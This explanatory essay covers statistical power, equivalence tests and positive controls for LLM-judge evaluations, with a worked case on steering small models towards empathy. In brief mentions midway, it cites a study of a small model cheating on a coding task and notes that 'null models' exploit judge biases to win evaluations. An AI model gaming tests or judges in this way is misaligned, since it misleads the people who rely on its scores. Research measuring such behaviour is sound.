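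Ignoring statistical power can mislead a whole field. In *contextual cuing*, people find an object on a screen faster when its surroundings repeat an earlier layout. Many psychologists tested whether participants had noticed the repetition, got a null result and concluded that the learning was unconscious. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, by Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, questioned that conclusion. According to *Regressive research*, they pooled 67 experiments that had reported no awareness and found a small but clear awareness effect (*d* = 0.16). The awareness tests had an average power of only about 0.2, so each null result was weak evidence that participants were unaware.

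Vadillo and colleagues point out that a small sample or a noisy measure is enough to produce a null result. According to *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), around half of scientific papers wrongly present a nonsignificant result as showing no effect.

### How a real effect disappears

Noise shrinks an effect but doesn't remove it. For 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher comparing two averages needs roughly this many texts in each group:

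texts per group = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting a *d* of 0.5 takes 63 texts per group. If the instrument has a reliability of 0.4, the observed *d* is 0.5 × √0.4, or 0.32, and detecting it takes 157 texts per group. The required number is proportional to 1 / reliability, so here it is 2.5 times as large.

Wrong labels shrink the measured difference too. When a judge sorts replies into empathic and unempathic, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Collot and colleagues). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its multiplier is 0.6, so a true rise from 50% to 60% appears as a rise from 60% to 66%. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 1,010 replies from each version, compared with 385 for a perfect judge. The multiplier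 is 0 for a judge that labels everything empathic (1 + 0 − 1) or flips a coin (0.5 + 0.5 − 1), so no sample is large enough to detect a difference with either.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can estimate the true share from the reported one, using a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't make a null result more conclusive, because it enlarges the margin of error in the same proportion as the difference. If it divides both by 0.6, for example, a reported rise of 6 points, give or take 8, becomes 10 points, give or take 13. If the judge can't detect the quality at all, the correction is undefined because it would divide by zero.

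*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for correcting a judge's errors. In one, people label some of the replies, and the judge's average is adjusted by the average gap between their labels and the judge's. This method still works if the judge labels every reply empathic, but only because the judge's labels then cancel out and the estimate comes entirely from the human labels.

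If retraining a chatbot changes the judge's error rates, the judge's scores can fail to show a real difference. Suppose the share of empathic replies rises from 50% to 60%, but the retrained chatbot expresses empathy in less familiar ways, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Its false-positive rate stays at 0.3. The reported share is then 60% both before retraining (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) and after (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A larger sample would not correct this error, and would make researchers more confident that the share had not changed.

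More data also can't help when an instrument's scores don't change at all, as with Ana's warmer reply. A ceiling has the same effect if every reply already has the top score, but if only some do, it shrinks the measured difference. Suppose 80% of the old chatbot's replies already have the top score and retraining makes every reply half a point warmer. Only the other 20% can score higher, so the average rises by at most 0.1 points. A large enough study would detect that rise but would underestimate the improvement by a factor of at least five.

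### The smallest effect a study could have detected

Power depends on the size of the effect, so "the study had 80% power" is incomplete without a size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical random error in the measured difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84, which gives 80% power. If the company's 500 scores per version have an SD of 1 point, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or about 0.18 points.

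*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises setting the target effect size before the study, at the smallest change that would alter a decision rather than the change one hopes to report. It also cites an example in which sampling more responses to each question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Sampling more responses helps more when a larger share of the noise comes from variation between responses to the same question.

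*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how differently language models use the same stored memories, shows how to report a null result when a study is too small to rule out a small effect. Clarifying ambiguous memories changed the main score by 0.009, while the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. The paper concludes that the result fits a small effect at least as well as no effect. It also estimates that confirming an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as much data. That estimate assumes the true effect equals the observed one, although the confidence interval ran from −0.014 to 0.033. It would be better to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter to someone using the method.

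A null result can also lead to a bad decision. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes a project to adapt a small language model for teaching computer science in Chinese. The team used an LLM judge to compare a retrained version with the one in use on 144 questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. The judge picked no consistent winner on 22 questions, and each version won 61 of the other 122, so the team kept the old version. Later, on 1,359 multiple-choice questions, the retrained version got 70.8% right and the old one 67.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.008).

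The judge's comparison had 80% power only if the better version truly won about 63% of the decided questions. If it truly won 55%, the power was 16%, and reaching 80% would take about 983 questions, assuming the judge leaves a fifth of them undecided. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed the judge's verdict more often when the versions were similar, on up to 21.5% of questions, compared with about 12% when they differed clearly.

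A 61–61 tie between two versions is good evidence against a large preference by the judge, but almost no evidence against a small one. Calling the result "nonsignificant" leaves this out. Halsey recommends comparing how likely the data are under two specific hypotheses. The tie is about 70 times as likely if the judge has no preference as it is if the judge truly prefers one version 63% of the time, but only 1.8 times as likely as it is if the true preference is 55%. By a convention that Halsey cites, a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong.

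Zhang and Fan go too far in calling the retrained version strictly better. They argue that it beat the old version on facts and matched it on open-ended answers, but they also blame that tie on the judge's poor resolution. The retrained version's true win rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 59%. Multiple-choice accuracy can't resolve this uncertainty, because a model can know more facts without explaining them any better.

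### Equivalence tests

A study can rule out effects large enough to matter, although it can't show that an effect is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, which uses two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, say 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. One test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were +0.2 or more, and the other checks whether the data would be surprising if it were −0.2 or less. If the data would be surprising in both cases, the researcher concludes that the true difference lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

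The same test is easier to picture as a confidence interval. With 5% one-sided tests, the whole 90% interval has to fit between the bounds. If the company's new chatbot scored 0.03 points higher than the old one, the interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.13, which is within the bounds of −0.2 and 0.2.

Lakens applies the method to a replication of a study in which people exposed to organic food had made harsher moral judgments (*d* = 0.81). The replication, with 184 people, found averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. Its authors had set the bound at a *d* of 0.48, the effect that the small original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting. The test ruled out effects that large. (Lakens converts the bound to 0.384 points, but with an SD of 0.894 it should be 0.43. The conclusion is the same either way.)

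For 80% power, an equivalence test needs about 17.1 / bound² texts per group, which is 191 for a bound of *d* = 0.3 and about 70 for *d* = 0.5. This calculation assumes that the true difference in scores is zero. A judge that can't detect warmth always meets that assumption, however much warmer the new chatbot is than the old one. With 191 replies per version and a bound of 0.3, a test using such a judge will find equivalence 80% of the time, and with several thousand it will almost always do so. A judge that gives every reply a 4 produces the strongest apparent evidence of equivalence, because its scores don't vary and the confidence interval has zero width.

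To avoid this, the researcher can convert the bound to the scale of the instrument's scores. With a reliability of 0.4, a true *d* of 0.3 should appear as 0.19, and ruling out 0.19 takes about 476 replies per version instead of 191. For a judge that sorts replies into two classes, the researcher multiplies the bound by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the instrument cannot detect the quality at all, the converted bound is zero, so no confidence interval can fit within it.

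Bayesian methods have the same weakness. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, averaging over a range of plausible effect sizes. Halsey describes factors near 1 as a sign that the data are too insensitive to favour either hypothesis, and a factor of 10 as strong evidence for no effect. But the data here are the judge's scores, so a judge that can't detect the quality it is scoring will, given enough replies, produce a Bayes factor well above 10 in favour of no effect.

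### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

These calculations leave out what drug regulators call *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from ICH E10, an international guideline that the FDA published in the United States as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The European Medicines Agency still lists the guideline as the current version in *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

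According to the guideline, when a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug was ineffective or the trial could not have distinguished an effective drug from a placebo. Standard drugs for depression and anxiety have beaten placebos in many well-controlled trials but often fail to in others. Patients on placebos may improve a lot, leaving little room for the drug to help, or the researchers may misclassify outcomes.

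The guideline's remedy is a trial with three groups, given the new drug, a placebo, or a drug already known to work. If only the known drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effective drug, and the new one probably isn't as good. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial has failed as a test.

The company could copy this design by adding a third version of its chatbot that it has deliberately made warmer and that people have confirmed is warmer. The judge would score unlabeled responses from all three versions. The added warmth should be about as large as the improvement the company hopes to find.

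The danger is greater when researchers want a null result. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The two drugs will look equally good if neither worked in that trial, so a careless trial can make a useless drug look effective. The FDA guideline warns that researchers then have less incentive to prevent errors that blur differences. An AI company that wants to show that an update didn't make its chatbot colder likewise has less incentive to fix a bad judge, since a worse judge makes a null result more likely.

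The same logic applies to side effects. A trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. Likewise, a company claiming that a new model isn't more sycophantic could also test a model that it has trained to flatter.

If a third group isn't possible, the guideline accepts evidence that similar trials have reliably detected effective drugs and that the researchers ran the new trial in much the same way. An LLM judge would need a record of detecting differences of the relevant size in similar replies, with the same model, prompt and settings. Past success on forum posts with an older version of the model would not qualify, because both the texts and the model differ.

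### Four verdicts

Combining the controls with the confidence interval gives four possible verdicts. In this table, the smallest change that matters is 0.2 points, and each interval is the 95% confidence interval for the change in score after retraining.

| Verdict | What the controls showed | Example interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect found | The instrument ignored irrelevant differences | +0.15 to +0.35 | Empathy probably rose |
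| Effects above a stated size ruled out | The instrument registered a 0.2-point difference | −0.07 to +0.11 | Any change is smaller than 0.2 points |
| Too little data | The instrument registered a 0.2-point difference | −0.10 to +0.30 | Undecided, so score more replies |
| Unmeasurable | Nobody has shown that the instrument can register a 0.2-point difference | −0.02 to +0.02 | Nothing about empathy, so test or change the instrument |

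The least informative study in the table has the narrowest interval, so it would seem to be the best evidence of no effect to a researcher who looked only at the intervals.

Lakens also lists four outcomes for a difference in scores, which can be detectable, too small to matter, both, or undetermined. Both can be true in a very large study, where an interval of +0.03 to +0.08 would mean that the chatbot became warmer, but by too little to matter. None of these outcomes covers an instrument that can't detect the effect, so the researcher has to check for that before running the equivalence test.

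"Unmeasurable" describes a study and its instrument, so a better instrument might measure the same effect easily. The term also covers an untested instrument, which may work well. In that case, a positive control might be enough to turn the old null result into evidence.

Zhang and Fan's tie belongs under "too little data". Their judge had split 87 to 39 in an earlier comparison on 144 questions, where the versions differed more, so it could detect a larger difference. An independent researcher's post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, reports a null result that rules out large effects. The author tried to stop a small language model from cheating on a coding task by suppressing an internal signal that predicted cheating, and saw no consistent change. Another intervention had moved the cheating rate from 4% to 44%, so the scoring could register a large effect. The author had 30 to 50 responses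 per condition and claims to have ruled out a large, consistent effect, but not a 20-point effect in a single condition.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) apply a verdict very close to "unmeasurable". They tested whether rewording the instructions changes the decisions of 25 LLM judges. Each judge saw every item twice with one wording and twice with another. They calculated the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement between wordings minus its agreement with itself when the wording stayed the same.

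This measure fails for a very noisy judge. A judge that answers yes or no at random agrees with itself 50% of the time whether or not the wording changes, so the difference is zero and the judge appears unaffected by wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report but don't interpret results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting made a judge noisy enough to hide the entire effect, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. In the main study, one judge seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent program than when the team queried it directly, because its agreement with itself had dropped sharply.

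### Can blaming the instrument rescue any theory?

If researchers can dismiss any unwelcome null result as a failed measurement, no result will count against their theory. Someone convinced that the retraining worked could reject one judge after another until one's scores showed an effect.

The best protection is to choose the controls before anyone knows the results. In a *Registered Report*, reviewers assess a study's plan in advance, and a journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. PCI Registered Reports, which organises such reviews, asks whether the plan includes enough "outcome-neutral" checks, which don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Examples include positive controls and checks that scores aren't stuck at the top or bottom of the scale. If a crucial check fails, reviewers can reject the finished paper. The Association for Psychological Science's *Registered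 Reports at AMPPS* describes a similar requirement.

PCI Registered Reports cites a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth as an example of a good positive control. If the spacecraft's instruments had found no signs of life on Earth, finding none on another planet would have been little evidence that the planet was lifeless.

Fixing the controls in advance also limits what the theory's supporters can say about a null result. If the judge passes the agreed control and the study then rules out a 0.2-point change, they can't blame the judge. If they could choose controls afterwards, they could keep running them until one failed. Even a good judge that fails any one control only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent controls. The smallest effect of interest also has to be fixed in advance, because supporters could otherwise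 keep lowering it until every null counted as "too little data".

Even if the judge detects the empathy added to the control replies, a supporter of the retraining can argue that it produced a subtler kind that the judge missed. This may be true, since a judge that notices added sympathy might miss a better-chosen question. But the supporter should then have to write some replies with this subtler empathy and show that people can recognise it. If people can't tell those replies from the old ones, no reader of the chatbot's replies would care about the claimed difference.

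### Does checking only null results favour positive findings?

Doubting null results while accepting positive ones would badly distort the evidence. If 100 studies test retraining methods that have no effect, a 5% false-positive rate will produce about 5 positive results and 95 nulls. If critics examine only the nulls and dismiss 80 of them as failed measurements, 5 of the remaining 20 studies will be positive, raising the share of positive results from 5% to 25%.

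Positive findings also need a check, and the appropriate one is a negative control. Under FDA guidance, a trial that finds one treatment superior has demonstrated its assay sensitivity. That is reasonable for a well-run trial with an outcome everyone trusts. But a difference in an LLM judge's scores shows only that the judge responded to something, which might be the length of the replies.

Passing a positive control doesn't show that a judge measures empathy, because a judge that scores longer replies higher will pass whenever the warmer replies are also longer. Usami and colleagues cite evidence that "null models", which give the same canned answer to every prompt, can achieve high win rates by exploiting judges' biases. A study that tested a null model with such a judge would report a large, statistically significant improvement.

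If the company's judge had scored the retrained chatbot 0.3 points higher, the researchers could add neutral sentences to the old replies until they were as long as the new ones. Before scoring the padded replies, they would need people to confirm that the padding hadn't made them warmer. If the padded replies also scored 0.3 points higher than the originals, the company would have no evidence that retraining had made its chatbot more empathic.

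## A worked case: steering a model towards empathy

In 2026, Haoran Jisun of the University of Southern California tried to make three small language models more empathic by changing their internal activity instead of their instructions. The study, *Detection != Reliable Control*, found a modest rise in warmth scores for one model and no rise in understanding scores for any of them. Before interpreting the flat understanding scores, Jisun tested whether the instruments could have detected a change. Those tests have weaknesses that affect how much we can conclude from the flat scores.

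The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. All three came out in 2024 and are far less capable than current models, but anyone can download them and change their internal computations.

### Adding and removing a direction

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called *activations*. Llama's lists have 4,096 numbers. To find a direction for warmth, Jisun took 100 forum exchanges with an EPITOME score of 2 for emotional reactions and 100 with a score of 0, ran them through a model and recorded its activations at the last token. The *direction* is the average for the warm exchanges minus the average for the others. Jisun built a direction for understanding the same way, using the scores for interpretations.

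*Steering* adds some of the direction to the model's activations while it writes a reply. *Ablation* removes whatever amount of the direction the activations already contain. If *h* is a token's activations and *u* is the direction scaled to a length of 1:

steering: new *h* = *h* + *ασu*

ablation: new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, and *α* sets the strength. Suppose each token had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) in the warm exchanges and (1, 1) in the others. The direction would be (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling. If a token's activations were (2, 5) and *σ* were 0.5, steering at *α* = 8 would change them to (6, 5), and ablation would change them to (0, 5).

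Jisun steered at one layer at a time, with *α* between −8 and 8, and ablated at every layer. For steering, the models answered 40 prompts that described emotional problems and 10 neutral ones. They always output the most likely next token, so any difference between two replies to the same prompt came from the intervention.

The directions detected the difference between high and low scores well, with a *d* of 1.3 to 2.3 on exchanges that Jisun had held out. After Jisun removed the part that a summary of the wording could predict, *d* was still 0.67 to 1.10. But a direction that detects something won't necessarily control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates real from fake items in a test of hallucination. A different direction changes the model's behaviour, and it separates the same items much less well.

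### What the instruments could tell apart

Jisun scored the replies with two LLM judges, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot AI, which rated warmth and understanding separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Jisun also used Sharma and colleagues' EPITOME classifier, retrained on the Reddit exchanges. It gave each reply an expected level between 0 and 2 for each facet and could process at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words.

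Before any steering, Jisun checked as a positive control whether each instrument could separate replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones. The table gives Cohen's *d*.

| Facet | Model | GPT-4o | Moonshot | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Llama | 4.16 | 3.19 | 2.93 |
| Warmth | Qwen | 4.26 | 2.98 | 2.67 |
| Warmth | Gemma | 3.65 | 3.26 | 4.39 |
| Understanding | Llama | 2.65 | −0.06 | 0.70 |
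| Understanding | Qwen | 3.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Understanding | Gemma | 2.68 | 1.53 | 0.67 |

All three instruments passed easily on warmth, and the judges agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 to 0.84. The results for understanding conflicted. GPT-4o's scores showed a very large difference in every model, while the scores from Moonshot's judge showed one only in Gemma. The judges' alpha was 0.44 for Gemma, 0.24 for Llama and −0.02 for Qwen. When Jisun added 30 neutral prompts to test the classifier more fairly, its *d* for understanding was 0.62 for Llama, 0.67 for Gemma and exactly 0.00 for Qwen.

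The judges may have interpreted "understanding" differently. Both scales ran from "no understanding" to "deep understanding", and a correct answer to a factual question arguably shows deep understanding of it. If Moonshot's judge scored answers that way, it would give the two groups similar scores. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have shown a halo effect, giving warm replies credit for understanding. The scores alone can't show which judge was right.

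This control is also flawed for every row of the table, because emotional and neutral prompts differ in topic as well as in how much empathy they call for. Jisun partly addressed this by replacing the prompt with a placeholder and running the classifier again. Its *d* for warmth barely changed (3.6, 3.1 and 4.5, compared with 3.5, 3.1 and 4.8), so it wasn't just relying on the prompt. But replies also reveal the topic, so even a cold reply to someone whose sibling won't speak to them is easy to tell from a cold answer to a factual question.

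### A partial gain in warmth

Adding the warmth direction at full strength raised the classifier's average warmth score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Llama's gain appeared only at a layer where the direction was more mixed up with surface wording, so Jisun treats it as exploratory.

The gain in Qwen is probably not due to chance. The score rose steadily with the strength of steering. Twelve random directions of the same size raised it by only 0.02 on average, and none matched the warmth direction. Adding the understanding direction didn't raise it at all, so the classifier's score doesn't rise with every change related to empathy. GPT-4o's warmth ratings for Qwen also rose, by 0.66 points between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering. That is below the one-point threshold Jisun had set for practical importance, and the ratings from Moonshot's judge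 didn't confirm the rise.

Jisun describes the 0.29-point gain as about 26% of Qwen's "natural gap", the 1.10-point difference between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The replies to neutral prompts hardly changed, so steering did not take cold replies a quarter of the way to being warm. Nearly all the gain came from the 40 emotional prompts, whose replies were already warm. Averaged over those alone, the gain was about 0.29 × 50 / 40, or 0.36 points.

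Gemma's near-zero result deserves more suspicion than Jisun gives it. As Jisun raised the steering strength to 24, the text kept changing but the warmth score levelled off. Jisun describes Gemma's warmth scores in the ablation experiment as at the ceiling. If the scores were also near the ceiling here, the classifier couldn't have recorded much of an increase.

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found a gain of similar size in Qwen. They built directions from the same forum data and applied them at two strengths, one twice the other. The EPITOME classifier's warmth score for Qwen rose by 0.10 at the lower strength and 0.24 at the higher one. A GPT-5-mini judge, scoring on the same 0–2 scale, recorded rises of 0.14 and 0.20.

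Steering seems to raise Qwen's warmth scores, but it is less certain that it makes the replies more empathic, because the warmth direction and the classifier both come from EPITOME's labels for emotional reactions. If labellers gave extra credit for emotional vocabulary, steering could add that vocabulary and the classifier would give the replies higher scores. Jisun acknowledges that only human ratings could separate added empathy from added emotional language.

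### Whether people would notice

Jisun recruited six unpaid volunteers online to compare pairs of replies. Before interpreting their views of the steered replies, Jisun checked whether they could pick out the warmer or more understanding reply in pairs written to differ in that quality, and found that they couldn't. On the eight warmth pairs, they chose the intended reply in 23 of 42 answers, not counting six answers of "same". On the eight understanding pairs, they chose it in 21 of 47.

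With 42 choices, the panel's true success rate on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%, so the panel was not good at this task. It is unclear whether this was because the volunteers judged poorly or because the pairs were unsuitable. One person wrote the pairs, and readers may not have seen the differences that person had in mind.

The volunteers also compared eight of Qwen's unsteered replies with the steered versions. They preferred the unsteered reply 16 times and the steered one 13 times, and answered "same" 19 times. Jisun rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that readers see no difference, because the same panel had missed deliberate differences. Under the four verdicts, the effect on human readers is unmeasurable with this panel.

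Larger or better-prepared panels have noticed the effects of steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions. Their 190 raters, who had first passed a test of recognising emotions in text, saw more of the intended emotion as the steering grew stronger, for every emotion except surprise. Ratings of fear, for example, rose from 0.85 to 4.80 on a scale from 0 to 7. A similar panel might still have missed Qwen's gain in warmth, which was far smaller.

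In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) came closer to measuring empathy. They steered the same Llama model that Jisun used, but only at an early layer and at the positions where a preliminary analysis had located the behaviour. Three annotators, who had practised on 75 items, rated the "emotional quality" of the steered replies at 3.50 out of 5 on average. Unsteered replies averaged 2.38, and replies with the direction added at every layer and position averaged 2.61. But emotional quality here means a suitable tone. Ratings of how natural the replies sounded also rose by exactly as much, so the annotators may simply have found the steered replies better. Some groups also had as few as 10 replies.

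### A classifier that never chose the middle level

Adding the understanding direction changed the text but didn't raise any model's understanding scores. Jisun prints two replies, produced under different interventions, to someone whose sibling has stopped talking to them. One begins "I'm so sorry to hear that you're going through this", and the other "I can sense the pain in your voice". The replies share few words, but GPT-4o gave them nearly the same ratings.

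Jisun concludes that the effect on understanding is unmeasurable, partly because of how the classifier behaved on 617 held-out forum exchanges:

| Level chosen by labellers | Classifier: 0 | Classifier: 1 | Classifier: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 38 | 0 | 231 |

The classifier never chose level 1 for understanding, but it was still 82% accurate because only 23 of the exchanges belonged there. Jisun argues that a classifier that uses only two levels is too coarse to register small changes in understanding. It didn't have this problem with warmth, where it correctly identified 73% of the weak exchanges.

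That argument isn't very strong. If we ignore the 23 exchanges at level 1, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.85, which would preserve about 71% of a true difference between two groups of forum replies. Jisun also used expected levels, which can change even when the most probable level doesn't. The classifier's *d* of 0.00 on Qwen's replies is more worrying, because it suggests that a classifier that works on forum replies may not work on a chatbot's.

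The classifier's 64-token limit is another reason for doubt, because steered replies could be up to 90 tokens long. If a reply opened with sympathy and then turned to what the person was going through, the classifier might not have processed the second part.

### Sixteen pairs that differ in understanding

Jisun also built a finer control from 16 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair open and close with the same words. In the middle, one names what the person is going through, while the other acknowledges it only in general terms. The classifier should score the more specific reply higher for understanding and both about the same for warmth.

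It gave the more specific reply a higher understanding score in 11 of the 16 pairs. The average difference was 0.12 points, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). The standardised effect, *d*_z (the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences), was 0.38. On warmth, the more specific replies scored an average of 0.09 points lower.

From this, Jisun concludes in the abstract that the classifier is "too coarse to resolve" the differences that steering would produce. But a control can also produce a misleading null. *Sample Size Justification*, a guide to planning studies, recommends calculating a test's power across a wide range of possible effect sizes. With 16 pairs, a paired test has 80% power only if the true *d*_z is about 0.75. Power falls to about 46% if the true *d*_z is 0.50, and to about 30% if it is 0.38, the observed value.

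So if the classifier does respond to such differences with a *d*_z of 0.38, this control would miss them 70% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of such an effect should lower that only to about 42% after this null result. The control would need about 56 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

The steering experiment was also larger than the control, with replies to 50 prompts, which would give about 75% power for the same *d*_z. The classifier could therefore fail Jisun's control and still detect an equally large change in the experiment. The actual power would probably be lower, because two freely written replies vary in more ways than two replies that share an opening and a closing.

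The volunteers did no better than chance on pairs that Jisun had written to differ in understanding. This weakens the control further, because the problem may lie in the pairs rather than the classifier.

Elsewhere Jisun makes the more cautious claim that the classifier "lacks demonstrated sensitivity" to fine differences. That claim still holds despite these objections, and it is enough to support a verdict of "unmeasurable".

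### What the flat scores can rule out

The flat scores may still be evidence against large effects. GPT-4o's ratings of understanding differed by 2.65 to 3.25 standard deviations between replies to emotional and neutral prompts, yet they stayed flat when Jisun steered the model. Many replies to emotional prompts probably had high ratings already, leaving little room to rise. But ratings could have fallen when Jisun steered *away* from understanding, and they didn't. If steering had changed understanding by anything close to the difference between those two groups of replies, the ratings should have changed too. This inference holds only if GPT-4o was rating understanding and not warmth or topic.

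The classifier's scores could change too. When Jisun added the *warmth* direction, the classifier's understanding score fell by 0.22 points in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen. By Jisun's own rule, detecting an effect shows that the instrument is sensitive enough to detect one of that size, so a rise of about 0.2 points from Llama's understanding direction should have been detectable. Instead, the score fell by 0.11, which wasn't statistically significant. The fall after adding warmth does not prove that the classifier was measuring understanding, because it may have been lowering its score for emotional language.

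It would have helped to include replies from models told to show more understanding, just as a clinical trial may include a group that gets a proven drug. Instructions often change a model's replies more than steering does. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting beat every method of steering through a model's internal representations.

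Ha and colleagues tried both steering and prompting, with puzzling results. They steered Llama, Qwen and Mistral 7B towards understanding and scored the replies to 200 posts on EPITOME's 0–2 scale:

| Model | Classifier, unsteered | Change at strength 1 | Change at strength 2 | GPT-5-mini, unsteered | Change at strength 1 | Change at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.46 | +0.32 | +1.08 | 1.875 | +0.030 | +0.065 |
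| Qwen | 0.16 | +0.16 | +0.47 | 1.775 | −0.060 | −0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | +0.35 | +1.36 | 1.750 | +0.085 | +0.150 |

The classifier scored the unsteered replies low on understanding and the steered ones much higher. GPT-5-mini already gave the unsteered replies close to the maximum score, so its scores had almost no room to rise. For Llama, the largest possible rise was 0.125.

The classifier in this study also effectively used only two levels for understanding, yet its scores changed a lot. So the lack of a middle level can't by itself explain why Jisun's scores stayed flat. The two studies differed in how they built the directions, where they applied them and which posts the models answered, and any of these might explain the different results.

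But the results of Ha and colleagues' prompts suggest that the classifier wasn't tracking understanding very well. The prompts told the models to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask an open-ended question. The classifier's score for exploration rose from 0.12 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.04 to 1.70 in Qwen, so the models evidently followed the instruction to ask a question. The understanding score hardly changed, from 0.41 to 0.39 in Llama and from 0.16 to 0.13 in Qwen. Either the models didn't follow the instruction to show understanding, or the classifier didn't detect that they had.

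One of the printed examples, a response to a post about stopping to lie on the grass on the way home, supports the same conclusion. The steered reply agrees and makes general remarks about how calming nature is, and the classifier raised its understanding score from 0 to 2. Ha and colleagues collected no human ratings and say these are needed before anyone treats the higher scores as an improvement in support. Without them, the large changes in the classifier's scores can't establish that steering increases understanding.

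### Shorter replies from Gemma

Removing the understanding direction had no clear effect on Llama or Qwen. Jisun used only 15 prompts for each model, enough to detect a change of about one point on GPT-4o's scale, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

GPT-4o scored Gemma's understanding 0.53 points lower than it did when random directions were removed. When Jisun repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, the difference was 0.40. Effects often shrink like this when researchers follow up the most striking result of a small pilot. The effect Jisun measured for Llama's warmth direction also shrank, from 1.38 points with 8 prompts to 0.62 with 50.

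Ablation also made Gemma's replies shorter, from about 100 words to 66. Jisun used regression to estimate how much of the drop in understanding remained when length was held constant, and then when the analysis also compared replies to the same prompt:

| Adjustment | GPT-4o (1–7 scale) | Classifier (0–2 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Length | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Length and prompt | −0.13 | −0.19 |

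GPT-4o's rating rose by about 0.0067 points for each extra word, so losing 34 words would lower it by 0.23, more than half of the original drop. After both adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining change ran from −0.35 to +0.08. Length could therefore explain all of GPT-4o's drop, but the interval is also consistent with a real loss of understanding.

The drop in the classifier's scores remained after both adjustments, with an interval from −0.35 to −0.03. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply, and most of Gemma's replies were probably longer than that even after ablation, so it usually read the same amount of text from both versions. Words missing from the end of those replies couldn't have lowered their scores, so something in the opening sentences must have changed as well.

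The evidence for a loss of understanding is only moderate. In a simpler check, Jisun averaged the scores of the five replies with random directions removed for each prompt, then adjusted for length. The drop was similar, at 0.22 points, but not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The classifier may also have been responding to some other change in those opening sentences.

The adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect if Gemma's replies became shorter because they described less of what people were going through. This matters more for GPT-4o because the adjustment changed its result so much.

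Jisun considers the classifier's 0.20-point drop interpretable because it is about as large as the 0.21-point gap between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts, which the classifier could detect. The same reasoning should apply to a rise, so the absence of a 0.20-point rise when Jisun *added* the direction is also informative. For Gemma, it is better to say that steering towards understanding had no effect that large on the classifier's score, and that smaller effects remain unmeasurable.

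### A higher success rate with a different measure

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) reports much more successful steering. The success rate was 65.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models Jisun tested, and 61.7% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training, had a success rate of 94.4% when steered towards empathy.

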